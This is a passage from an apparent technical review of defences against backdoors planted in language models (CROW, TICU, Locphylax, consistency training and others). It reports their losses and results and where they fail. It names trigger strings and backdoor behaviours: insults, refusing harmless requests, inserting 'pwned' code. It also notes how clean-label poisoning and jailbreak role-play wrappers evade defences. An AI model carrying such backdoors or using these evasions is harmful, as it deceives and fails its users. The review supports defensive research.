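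BEEAR might work without finding the trigger's drift. The search for "Sure" could instead find the general direction between refusal and compliance mentioned earlier, and the outer stage would then make refusals harder to overturn by any means. This would explain why the method works on triggers of such different lengths and positions. It would also explain why, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, BEEAR may fail if the attacker wants something unrelated to the defender's examples, such as making the model insert particular web links. Comparing the perturbation that BEEAR finds with the real trigger's drift in the same model would show which explanation is right.

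## Keeping hidden states consistent from layer to layer

BEEAR and targeted latent adversarial training both need examples of the behaviour the defender wants to remove, which are hard to supply if the defender suspects a backdoor but doesn't know what it does. CROW, by Min and colleagues, needs only ordinary instructions with good answers. They observed that a trigger disrupts the step from one layer to the next in a backdoored model. CROW therefore trains the model so that its hidden states change less between layers, even when the input embeddings have been disturbed.

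### One training step

For a text of $T$ tokens in a model with $N$ layers, the consistency loss is

$$L_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big).$$

Each term is zero if the layer leaves the direction of the token's hidden state unchanged. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so the loss averages over 31 steps. As written, the formula leaves out the step from the token embeddings to the first layer, although Min and colleagues report that the trigger's disturbance was largest there.

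For each batch of clean examples, training does the following.

1. It runs the text through the model, records the hidden states at every layer, and computes $L_{\text{cons}}$.
2. It computes how $L_{\text{cons}}$ responds to each number in the token embeddings $H^{(0)}$, and moves every number by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$H^{(0)}_{\text{adv}}=H^{(0)}+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{H^{(0)}}L_{\text{cons}}\big).$$

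3. It runs the model again from the altered embeddings and computes the consistency loss of this second run, $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$.
4. It updates the weights to reduce

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{LM}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}},$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss on the unaltered text.

The second step computes the perturbation with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one gradient step, compared with ten in FARE and six in GARD. The main experiments use $\epsilon=0.1$. A token embedding in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so each token moves a Euclidean distance of $0.1\sqrt{4096}=6.4$. Min and colleagues varied the size of the gradient step but did not try a longer search. As with logit pairing, the loss could therefore fall partly because the search has become less effective.

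CROW requires only that the perturbed hidden states change gradually from layer to layer. Unlike FARE and GARD, it doesn't compare the perturbed run with the clean one, so the perturbed states could change gradually and still lead to a different answer from the clean ones.

### The original tests

Min and colleagues planted five kinds of backdoor (BadNets, VPI, Sleeper, MTBA and CTBA) in Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The sentiment-steering backdoors made the model insult the user, typically with "You are stupid!", and the targeted-refusal backdoors made it decline harmless instructions with a stock apology. The researchers also planted a BadNets backdoor that made two CodeLlama models insert a line printing "pwned" into Python code.

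The five attacks share three trigger strings. BadNets uses the made-up word "BadMagic", VPI the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" and Sleeper the phrase "Current year: 2024". MTBA and CTBA reuse these strings, one at a time or all together. VPI can respond to a topic, but its trigger here was a fixed phrase.

To repair each model, they fine-tuned it for five passes over 100 clean examples from Alpaca, the instruction dataset they had also used to build the poisoned training data. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Each repair took between 2.2 minutes (Llama-2-7B) and 3.8 minutes (CodeLlama-13B) on one A100 GPU. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same models on the same 100 examples without the consistency loss.

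The table gives averages over the five attacks for the first six rows and single results for the code models. The MT-Bench scores cover only the first turn of each conversation, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Model and task | ASR, no defence | ASR, plain fine-tuning | ASR, CROW | MT-Bench, no defence | MT-Bench, plain fine-tuning | MT-Bench, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 33.15 | 10.17 | 0.52 | 2.51 | 5.27 | 3.77 |
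| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 92.09 | 66.41 | 4.72 | 4.39 | 4.61 | 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B, sentiment | 57.23 | 30.31 | 2.08 | 2.65 | 5.48 | 4.59 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.12 | 62.97 | 7.00 | 4.99 | 4.79 | 4.56 |
| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 53.33 | 42.51 | 1.81 | 3.41 | 5.30 | 3.93 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.28 | 78.36 | 1.72 | 5.18 | 5.11 | 4.54 |
| CodeLlama-7B, code | 63.41 | 3.07 | 0.87 | 3.00 | 4.76 | 3.95 |
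| CodeLlama-13B, code | 72.97 | 9.92 | 2.99 | 3.18 | 4.83 | 4.53 |

The average of 92.09% doesn't match the five results it is based on, which average 84.09%. A misprint in the Sleeper result (54.91% instead of 94.91%) would explain the difference. CROW's average of 4.72% is correct, and the reduction is large either way.

Four of CROW's 30 results for sentiment and refusal have an ASR above 5%, although Min and colleagues write that it consistently brought ASR below that level. The two highest are both for refusal, at 19.63% for BadNets on Llama-2-7B and 25.00% for CTBA on Llama-2-13B. The other two are 7.50% and 7.20%. Plain fine-tuning left ASRs of 98.45% and 84.15% in the two worst cases, so the consistency loss still made a considerable difference there.

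The benefit is much smaller for code. Plain fine-tuning reduced the ASR of CodeLlama-7B from 63.41% to 3.07%, which left little for CROW to improve.

CROW also lowered the success rate of two backdoors that responded to mentions of Joe Biden, from 38.09% to 0.58% and from 89.10% to 3.52%. This is some evidence that the method works on triggers that fit naturally into a prompt. But a person's name is a fairly specific cue, and these tests did not include triggers based on writing style or sentence structure.

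### The cost in helpfulness

CROW scores lower on helpfulness than plain fine-tuning in all eight rows, by between 0.2 and 1.5 points, and the gap is widest for sentiment steering on Llama-2-7B. It scores higher than the undefended models in five rows, but that comparison is misleading because the attacks had already damaged those models. One backdoored Llama-2-7B model scored only 1.00 on MT-Bench. Training on 100 good answers repairs some of this damage, and repairs more without the consistency loss.

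The weight $\alpha$ determines how much helpfulness the defender gives up. With $\alpha=5.5$, reducing the average cosine distance by 0.01 lowers the total loss as much as reducing the next-token loss by 0.055. On CodeLlama-7B, ASR was 4.35% with $\alpha=0.5$, 0.87% with 5.5 and zero with 7. The MT-Bench score fell from 3.95 with $\alpha=5.5$ to 3.50 with 7 and 3.23 with 11, not far above the undefended model's 3.00.

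This test makes $\alpha$ look easier to choose than it is. Even the result for the smallest weight was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning's 3.07%, so fine-tuning alone may explain why every setting worked. The choice mattered more in the harder refusal tests. Min and colleagues used $\alpha=11$ for refusal and 5.5 for sentiment and code, and report that raising it by 1 lowered the ASR of 19.63% to below 3%.

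A real defender couldn't adjust the weight this way. Choosing between 5.5 and 11 by task requires knowing what the backdoor does, and the defender would need the trigger to measure the ASR of 19.63% that shows a higher weight is needed. The defender could always use a high weight, but this would make models that needed only a low one less helpful.

CleanGen, which Min and colleagues also tested on Llama-2-7B, avoids this loss because it does not change the model's weights. It runs a second, trusted model alongside the suspect one and replaces tokens to which the suspect model gives a suspiciously high probability. MT-Bench scores were between 4.8 and 4.9 for all ten backdoors, and no sentiment attack succeeded. The five refusal attacks still succeeded on 11% to 67% of prompts, and CROW did better against four of them. CleanGen also adds computation to every answer and requires a suitable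 second model.

### Which parts of the loss matter

Min and colleagues tested two simpler versions of the method on Llama-2-7B. One applies the layer-to-layer penalty to the clean text without perturbing it. The other keeps the perturbation but replaces the penalty with a single term that matches the clean and perturbed input embeddings. The table compares their ASRs, in per cent, with those of plain fine-tuning and the full method.

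| Training | BadNets, sentiment | BadNets, refusal | CTBA, sentiment | CTBA, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.00 | 94.50 | 63.33 | 82.16 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 21.70 | 98.45 | 26.13 | 46.41 |
| Matching input embeddings only | 2.56 | 98.00 | 9.29 | 30.22 |
| Layer penalty without perturbation | 1.59 | 48.97 | 3.21 | 18.82 |
| CROW | 0.53 | 19.63 | 2.08 | 2.38 |

For sentiment steering, the layer penalty achieves nearly all of the reduction without perturbation. It also preserves more helpfulness, with MT-Bench scores of about 4.2 compared with 3.8 for CROW. The perturbation is much more useful against refusal, where adding it cuts ASR from 18.82% to 2.38% for CTBA and from 48.97% to 19.63% for BadNets.

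Matching only the input embeddings gave an ASR of 2.56% on one task and 98.00% on the other, for the same attack on the same model. Min and colleagues conclude that a defence has to act on every layer, because small differences left at the input can grow in later layers. The result shows that success on one task is a poor predictor of success on another. It is weaker evidence for acting on every layer, because training can hardly reduce the distance between the two embeddings.

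The perturbed embedding is the clean one plus $\epsilon$ times a vector of signs, so the Euclidean distance between them is 6.4 for every token, whatever the weights are. The cosine between them can change only if the embeddings change, for example by growing longer. LoRA normally leaves the embedding table fixed, in which case the matching term would have no effect on training.

For BadNets refusal, matching gave almost the same result as plain fine-tuning (98.00% compared with 98.45%), but it did much better on sentiment. Either the matching term had some effect, or the two experiments differed in other settings, such as the learning rate.

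A more informative comparison would match the clean and perturbed hidden states at a later layer, where training can change the distance between them, as FARE and GARD do with image embeddings. This would show whether it is better to pull a perturbed input's hidden state toward its clean version or to keep its hidden states consistent from layer to layer. CROW's published tests don't include this experiment.

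### The near-isometry argument

Min and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why CROW should work. They assume that in a clean model, hidden states move only a small distance $\tau$ between layers:

$$\big\|H^{(l)}-H^{(l-1)}\big\|\le\tau.$$

A small change $\delta H^{(0)}$ to the input embeddings then passes through the network approximately as

$$\delta H^{(l)}\approx J^{(l)}J^{(l-1)}\cdots J^{(1)}\,\delta H^{(0)}.$$

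The Jacobian matrix $J^{(l)}$ describes how the output of layer $l$ responds to small changes in its input. If every layer stretches such changes, the effect of a trigger can grow exponentially. One argument for keeping consecutive hidden states close is that it makes each layer a near-isometry, a function that almost preserves distances. Each layer's Lipschitz constant would then be close to 1, and the trigger's effect could not grow.

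The first problem is that a small step doesn't imply a small Jacobian. Consider a layer that acts on a single number:

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x).$$

The step $f(x)-x$ is never larger than 0.01 in size, but the slope of $f$ at $x=0$ is $1+0.01\times1000=11$, so the layer stretches small differences there elevenfold. This is possible because the Jacobian depends on how quickly the step changes between neighbouring points, not on its size at any one point. With CROW's perturbation, training also checks a second point near each example, which may discourage this stretching but can't rule it out.

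Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a layer that doubles its input has a consistency loss of zero even though its Lipschitz constant is 2. Min and colleagues rely on normalisation to keep the lengths nearly constant, but in Llama-2 normalisation applies to the copy of the hidden state that each component receives as input. The running total passed from layer to layer can still grow.

Even a perfect isometry wouldn't remove a trigger's effect, because it preserves large differences as well as small ones. If a trigger changes the input embeddings by a distance of 5, the difference is still 5 at the last layer. A defence that brings the triggered input back toward the clean one has to shrink this difference, at least in the directions that affect the answer.

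Small steps do support a more limited claim. Suppose the step bound holds for both the clean and the triggered prompt. By the triangle inequality, the distance between their hidden states at a given token can then grow by at most $2\tau$ per layer:

$$\big\|H_t^{(N)}(x^t)-H_t^{(N)}(x)\big\|\le\big\|H_t^{(0)}(x^t)-H_t^{(0)}(x)\big\|+2N\tau.$$

This is most useful at the last token of the prompt, from which the model begins its answer. If the trigger is elsewhere in the prompt, the last token has the same embedding in both versions, so the first term on the right is zero. Any shift at this position must come from attention, which carries information over from the trigger. Keeping the steps small limits how much information attention can bring in.

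In practice the limit is loose. With 32 layers and hidden states of length $c$, steps of $0.1c$ correspond to a cosine similarity of 0.995 between consecutive layers. The limit on the shift is then $6.4c$, although two vectors of length $c$ can't be more than $2c$ apart. It excludes nothing unless the cosine exceeds about 0.9995. The step bound also isn't guaranteed to hold for triggered prompts, because CROW trains on perturbed clean ones.

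This version of the argument would also explain why a high $\alpha$ makes models less helpful. The last token has to collect information from the rest of the prompt for the model to answer it, and a penalty on large steps limits the effect of ordinary words as well as triggers. No experiment has tested this explanation.

The experiments support CROW better than the theory does. The layer penalty removed far more of the backdoors than fine-tuning on the same examples, and adding the perturbation improved the results further against refusal backdoors. But Min and colleagues report no measurements of the Jacobians, or of how far triggers move the hidden states after the repair, so the reason for the improvement is unknown.

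### Limits and independent tests

Min and colleagues acknowledge that $\alpha$ needs careful tuning and that they tested only backdoors planted by poisoning training data. They did not test attackers who replace the model's weights directly or who design a backdoor with CROW in mind. An attacker who knows about CROW could try to reduce the disruption between layers, for example by adding the consistency loss on triggered prompts while planting the backdoor, much as attackers of GARD trained their models to resist its searches. Whether such a backdoor would survive CROW is an open question.

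An attacker may not need to go that far. In all the attacks CROW was originally tested against, the triggered examples had altered answers. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, call this dirty-label poisoning and compare it with clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the desired label. They tested CROW on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with news topics, film reviews and a safety dataset, using a rare word, a natural phrase and a sentence style as triggers.

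CROW left an average ASR of 15.6% against the dirty-label attacks, with individual results between 11.6% and 21.5%. That average is well above most of the original figures but still a large reduction. Against the clean-label attacks, CROW left an average of about 90%. BEEAR's results were similar, at 17.3% and about 90%. RepGuard, a defence that reshapes the model's internal representations, showed the opposite pattern, leaving 91.7% for dirty-label attacks and 30.6% for clean-label ones.

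The undefended scores printed beside these results are unreliable. For news topics and film reviews, they are identical to the paper's scores for a different model, Gemma-2-9B. This doesn't affect the main finding for those two datasets, because undefended ASRs are also above 90% in the paper's separate results for Llama. On the safety dataset, the rare-word clean-label attack succeeded on 69.8% of inputs after CROW, compared with 62.5% without a defence in the separate results.

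To explain the difference, Zeng, Niu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state down into many features, few of which are active at once. For each backdoor on Gemma-2 with news topics, they took the 60 features that contributed most to the attacker's answer and compared how active those features were in clean and poisoned models, with and without the trigger.

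In dirty-label backdoors, 27 to 35 of the 60 features were strongly active only when a poisoned model received the trigger. In clean-label backdoors, only 10 to 16 were, and the largest group (23 to 26 features) was also active during normal processing. Zeng, Niu and colleagues conclude that CROW and BEEAR work when a backdoor produces a separate, abrupt disturbance, and fail when it builds on features that the model already uses.

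This is plausible, since a clean-label trigger might strengthen a normal signal without making any step between layers look unusual. But they did not examine which features remained after CROW or measure the layer-to-layer similarities for clean-label triggers. The right weight for these attacks may also differ from the weights that worked in CROW's original tests.

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested a stronger attacker, who builds the model and can poison as much of the training data as they like. They poisoned between 5% and 100% of the training examples, compared with less than 1% in CROW's experiments. The backdoors slanted the model's opinions of abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI, some in response to particular words and others to the topic itself. They ran CROW on Llama-2 chat models, using its released code and settings.

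CROW weakened the backdoors, but it also substantially lowered the models' scores on the MMLU exam. The attempts to plant a favourable bias are a poor test of the defence, because they barely worked even without it. On a scale where 0 is the least negative, the unmodified model scored 0.13 and the most favourable backdoored one 0.10. The unfavourable backdoors are a better test, since the strongest raised the average score to 0.48.

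The drop in MMLU scores suggests that CROW's original tests underestimated how much it harms models. Those tests relied on MT-Bench, where fine-tuning on 100 good answers might improve a damaged model's style enough to hide a loss of knowledge or reasoning. Comparing the MMLU scores of the same models after plain fine-tuning and after CROW would show how much of the drop comes from the consistency penalty.

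## Training on known, estimated or planted triggers

BEEAR, GARD and CROW all train on a computed disturbance because the defender doesn't know the trigger. A defender who knows the trigger, or can estimate it, can insert it into clean inputs and train the model to treat both versions alike. CleanCLIP also trains the model to treat an input and its augmented version alike, but its edits resemble the trigger only by chance. A defender with the real trigger can also measure the attack success rate (ASR), use it to choose the loss weights, and stop training once the ASR is low enough.

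*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing* (2024) compares its method with an earlier kind of fine-tuning that penalises large differences between a model's activations on clean and poisoned data. It also compares its method with BaEraser, which uses gradient ascent, a common way of making a model forget poisoned examples.

### Why gradient ascent can shift a trigger

Normal training lowers the loss on every example. Gradient ascent raises the loss on triggered examples, which makes the attacker's label less likely, while an ordinary loss on clean examples protects accuracy:

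$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{\text{clean}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x),y)\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{poisoned}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x^t),y^*)\big].$$

The subtracted term contains the attacker's label $y^*$ but not the correct one. Let $z_k$ be the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. The derivatives of the cross-entropy for label $y^*$ are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_{y^*}}=p_{y^*}-1,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_k}=p_k\quad\text{for } k\ne y^*.$$

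Gradient ascent therefore lowers the logit of the attacker's class and raises each of the others in proportion to the probability it already has. Suppose a news classifier reads a sports story containing a trigger and assigns a probability of 0.90 to business, the attacker's class, 0.07 to world news, 0.02 to sports and 0.01 to science. Gradient ascent raises the logit for world news 3.5 times as much as the logit for sports, so the model may well end up answering "world news".

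Chapagain and colleagues call this trigger shifting. The trigger still controls the answer, but ASR falls because the wrong answer is no longer the one the attacker chose.

The derivatives also help explain why it is hard to stop gradient ascent at the right moment. The gradient on the target's logit has size $1-p_{y^*}$, so it is smallest while the backdoor is fully active and largest once the model has stopped giving the attacker's answer. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* reports that gradient ascent on real triggered images could remove even BadCLIP from a CLIP model, but training for longer did harm. With triggers estimated by the detector DECREE, gradient ascent often removed the backdoor but substantially reduced clean accuracy.

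### How TICU works

Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning (TICU), a method by Chapagain and colleagues, trains text classifiers in four steps to give the same answer with and without the trigger.

1. A detection method called CUBE groups texts by their embeddings. Poisoned texts share a trigger, so they tend to form small, compact clusters, and CUBE marks these as suspect.
2. The defender looks for tokens or phrases that are unusually common in the suspect texts. For a syntactic trigger, the defender recovers the sentence template instead.
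3. The defender applies the estimated trigger to clean texts $x$ to get triggered copies $x^t$.
4. Training changes the poisoned model's weights, $\theta_0$, to minimise a loss with four parts.

With $h_\theta$ for the text's embedding just before the classification step, the loss for one pair is

$$\begin{aligned}L_{\text{TICU}}={}&\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda_{\text{pred}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x^t))+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_\theta(x^t)\,\|\,f_\theta(x))\big]\\&+\lambda_{\text{rep}}\big[1-\cos(h_\theta(x),h_\theta(x^t))\big]+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2 .\end{aligned}$$

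The first part keeps the model accurate on clean text. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$, which is zero only when two sets of probabilities are identical. The third aligns the embeddings, and the fourth keeps the model's weights close to their starting values. Chapagain and colleagues set the three $\lambda$ coefficients to 1, 0.1 and 0.05 in every experiment.

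The third part of TICU is an ordinary distance penalty. Despite its name, TICU has no contrastive objective in the usual sense, because it uses only matching pairs. The classification loss prevents collapse.

Unlike gradient ascent, the second part specifies where the lost probability should go, because the clean text's own probabilities serve as the target. Chapagain and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to turn a small divergence into a limit on how far the output can change:

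$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)} .$$

The total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. A divergence of 0.02 allows a TV of at most $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$, so no class can gain or lose more than 0.1 in probability. If the leading class is more than 0.2 ahead of every other class, the trigger can't change the prediction.

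The limit is slightly tighter for TICU's own loss, which adds the divergences in both directions. If they sum to 0.02, at least one is at most 0.01, so the total variation is at most 0.071. The limit holds only for a pair whose divergence the defender has measured, and Chapagain and colleagues stress that it guarantees nothing about triggers outside the estimated set.

### TICU's results

Chapagain and colleagues tested five models: BERT, DistilBERT, Llama-2-7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. They planted BadNets, AddSent and HiddenKiller backdoors using three datasets: SST-2 film reviews, AG News articles and HSOL, a set of social-media posts labelled for hate speech. In each of the 45 resulting configurations, they compared TICU with the strongest of three alternatives: gradient ascent, a more stable version called robust gradient ascent, and negative preference optimisation, which trains a model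 to avoid its triggered answers.

The primary measure is the absolute difference in accuracy on triggered texts, scored against the original labels, between the repaired model and a model retrained from scratch on clean data. TICU had a smaller gap than the competing method in 30 of the 45 configurations. The measure counts any difference from the retrained model against a method, even an improvement, and in five of the other 15 configurations TICU was more accurate on triggered texts than both the retrained model and the competing method.

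TICU does less well on the label-flip rate, which is the ASR on texts outside the target class. It beat the strongest alternative in only 17 configurations, including one of the 15 with HiddenKiller.

The two measures can disagree. On Llama-2-7B with HiddenKiller and film reviews, negative preference optimisation left an ASR of 5.96%, while TICU left 19.96%. But the model repaired with negative preference optimisation classified only 66.89% of the rewritten reviews correctly, compared with 79.35% for TICU and 78.99% for the retrained model. About half of the test reviews belong to the target class, so these figures imply that negative preference optimisation mislabelled about 60% of the target-class reviews and TICU about 21%. The model repaired with negative preference optimisation therefore tends to put rewritten reviews in the class the attacker didn't want, which is the two-class form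 of trigger shifting. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the 66.89% had a standard deviation of 13.86 points over three runs.

A high ASR after repair can also come from the rewriting. On HSOL with HiddenKiller, TICU left ASRs between 47% and 62% on all five models. Yet BERT's accuracy on the rewritten posts was 74.65%, almost the same as the retrained model's 74.77%. Rewriting a post may remove the words that determined its label, which would cause errors in a model without a backdoor too. The retrained model's ASR would show how much of the flipping comes from this, but Chapagain and colleagues don't report it.

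One of the two results that stand out as failures is on DistilBERT with HSOL and AddSent, where the published ASR is 60.30% after TICU, compared with 7.48% for robust gradient ascent. The 60.30% figure is doubtful because the same row gives an accuracy of 95.29% on triggered posts. Half of the posts lie outside the target class, so flipping 60.30% of them would leave an accuracy of at most about 70%. A misprint for 6.30% would fit the other numbers.

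The failure on Mistral with AG News and HiddenKiller looks real. The repaired model was 46.80% accurate on rewritten articles, 31.70 points below the retrained model, and its ASR was still 69.07%. Robust gradient ascent was slightly less accurate, at 32.58 points below the retrained model. It trains on the suspected poisoned texts, and TICU estimates its trigger from them, so a poor set of suspected texts could explain both failures. Chapagain and colleagues did not measure how many poisoned texts CUBE found, or run TICU with the true trigger, so errors in detection cannot be separated from weaknesses in the training.

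The repair cost little on clean text. On BERT, DistilBERT and Qwen2, clean accuracy stayed within two points of its value before TICU.

### Which parts of TICU's loss matter

Chapagain and colleagues also removed the parts of the loss one at a time. Without the penalty on weight changes, ASR rose from 9.33% to 40.93% for BadNets on Qwen2 with AG News, and from 47.55% to 89.54% for HiddenKiller on BERT with HSOL. Removing the prediction term raised ASR in every configuration they tried. Removing the representation term generally hurt less than removing the others.

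TICU's success is therefore only weak evidence that aligning embeddings helps, since most of the benefit seems to come from other parts of the loss. The comparison slightly disadvantages the representation term because its weight is a tenth of the prediction term's, and no experiment tried a larger weight.

The importance of the weight penalty is surprising because it holds the model close to its poisoned state, whereas PAR and feature shift tuning remove backdoors by pushing the model away from that state. Chapagain and colleagues say that the penalty prevents trigger shifting, but the ablation can't show this because it measured flips to the attacker's own class. Alternatively, the penalty may stabilise training, which ran for ten passes through the data.

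### Matching activations on wrapped prompts

A defender can also build pairs from cues that are already known. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used two kinds. The first is a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, which many models agree with, a fault called sycophancy. The second is a role-play or other text wrapped around a harmful request to get round the model's refusal. A wrapper resembles a trigger in that adding it changes the answer, although no attacker had planted anything in these models.

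Before training anything, they tested whether correcting the hidden states would correct the answer. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on a wrapped question and overwrote its hidden states with those from the clean question. Doing this at every layer raised the rate at which the model resisted the suggestion from 49% to 86%, while overwriting only layer 20 raised it to 65%. This result is more direct evidence for acting on many layers than CROW's comparison with input embeddings.

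Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model to produce these corrected hidden states by itself. With $x$ for the clean prompt, $x^w$ for the wrapped one and $\theta_0$ for the original weights, it minimises

$$\mathbb E_{t,l}\Big[\big\|H_t^{(l)}(x^w;\theta)-H_t^{(l)}(x;\theta_0)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

This loss is close to FARE's, with a squared Euclidean distance and a frozen copy of the model as the anchor. ACT applies the loss at every layer and uses a given wrapper, so it doesn't have to search for a perturbation.

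The average covers only the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share. When Irpan and colleagues compared all token positions, training diverged. The restriction makes sense because the shared tokens have the same meaning in both prompts, and any difference in their hidden states must come from the wrapper through attention. If a cue such as a backdoor trigger comes at the very end of a prompt, only the few closing tokens after it can be compared.

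They compared ACT with an existing method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which records the model's answer to the clean prompt and trains the model to give the same answer to the wrapped one. For jailbreaks, both methods used 830 to 1,330 examples in which the model refused the clean request but answered the wrapped one. The table shows the share of questions on which each model resisted a wrong suggestion, and the ASR of jailbreaks on the ClearHarm test set, both in per cent.

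| Model | Resisted, before | Resisted, ACT | Resisted, BCT | Jailbreak ASR, before | Jailbreak ASR, ACT | Jailbreak ASR, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |

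ACT and BCT were about equally effective against sycophancy on the Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT made almost no difference to sycophancy and lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam from 90.3% to 87.8%. BCT was much better than ACT against jailbreaks on all five models.

BCT also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On Gemini, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% with BCT, but only to 95.2% with ACT. On a different set of such prompts, ACT lowered the share from 89.5% to 81.4%, so the claim that ACT has virtually no effect on refusals is too strong. But that set has only 86 prompts, and the confidence intervals overlap.

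Irpan and colleagues had expected ACT either to be too hard to train or to work much better than BCT, which matches outputs. To see whether the two methods worked the same way, they tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. ACT reduced the distance between hidden states but hardly changed BCT's loss. BCT reduced its own loss but increased the distance between hidden states. The two models ended up almost equally resistant to sycophancy, so a model can learn to ignore a cue even as that distance grows.

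Using both losses at once brought no benefit against jailbreaks on Gemini. Averaged over two test sets, ASR was 5.7% with BCT alone and 6.6% with both. Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT's gradient dominated ACT's, because the weight on ACT's loss was only $10^{-4}$.

None of these experiments tests a planted backdoor. Both methods also assume that the model already behaves well on the clean prompt and that the defender can produce examples of the cue. For an unknown backdoor, the defender would first have to obtain the trigger, as TICU does.

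### Planting triggers to find others: Locphylax

A defender with no estimate of the attacker's trigger can plant a new one and hope that removing it also removes the attacker's. Locphylax, a two-stage method by Lin and colleagues, relies on their observation that planted and existing triggers form neighbouring clusters at a language model's final layer.

In the first stage, the defender teaches the suspect model to respond to two new triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", with a fixed answer, "What can I say". A clustering loss draws together the final-layer hidden states of inputs that contain these triggers. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the average hidden states for the two triggers, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the average squared distances from them. The four terms of the published loss then simplify to

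$$L_{\text{cluster}}=2\big(V_1+V_2+\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2\big).$$

This pulls triggered inputs toward one another, whereas TICU and FARE pull each altered input toward its clean version. The attacker's trigger doesn't appear in the loss. Lin and colleagues argue that the new training signal is strong enough to overwrite the old backdoor, so that the attacker's trigger also produces "What can I say".

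In the second stage, the defender trains the model to answer correctly when the planted triggers are present. If the attacker's trigger now works the same way as the planted ones, this training should disable it too.

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives some evidence that the attacker's trigger and the planted ones come to share a mechanism. Lin and colleagues disabled single attention heads, the units that select which earlier tokens to use, by making them attend evenly to everything. Before the new triggers were planted, disabling a head in the most important layer cut the success of the attacker's trigger by 40% on average. Afterwards, the average cut was 94%, and the most important layer had moved from layer 18 to layer 4, which the planted triggers also depended on.

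The main tests used film reviews and a backdoor that made the model begin its answer with "Aha". The trigger was a word, a phrase or a long passage, and it succeeded on 88% to 100% of inputs before any defence. The table gives the average percentage ASR after defence. Fine-Mixing blends the suspect model's weights with those of the original pre-trained model before fine-tuning, so it requires a trusted copy of the original.

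| Model | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-Mixing | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41.47 | 18.73 | 5.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.29 | 27.49 | 2.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.58 | 9.42 | 4.42 |

Average clean accuracy rose slightly on all three models. For the long trigger on Mistral, however, Fine-Mixing left a lower ASR than Locphylax (4.20%, compared with 7.80%). Lin and colleagues also tested the defence on backdoors planted through human feedback and direct edits to the weights, and report ASRs between 0% and 8.25% afterwards.

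They also tested a backdoor that begins with a refusal and then gives a harmful answer, the same pattern that defeated BEEAR in later tests. Locphylax reduced its ASR to zero on Mistral and Qwen. But the test appears to have used only 26 prompts, and a model that still gave harmful answers 11% of the time would score zero in about one run in 20. On Qwen, plain fine-tuning had already lowered the ASR from 100% to 7.69%, so this backdoor was not very persistent.

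### Defensive poisoning

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, plant their triggers earlier, while the model is first learning to follow instructions. Their method, MB-Defense, is for a developer who controls training but can't be sure the data is clean. The developer adds each of four short strings ("mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt") to 1% of the examples and pairs each string with its own sequence of random words as the answer. The model learns the attacker's backdoor and the four planted ones together.

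The developer then removes the planted backdoors using 128 clean examples $(x,y)$. For each one, $x_d$ is the instruction with a planted trigger and $y_d$ is the random-word answer. Writing $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability of an answer, training minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d\mid x_d)}\right),\qquad\lambda=0.1 .$$

The second term rewards the model for preferring the normal answer even when the trigger is present. Like BCT, it acts on the model's outputs and doesn't measure distance between hidden states.

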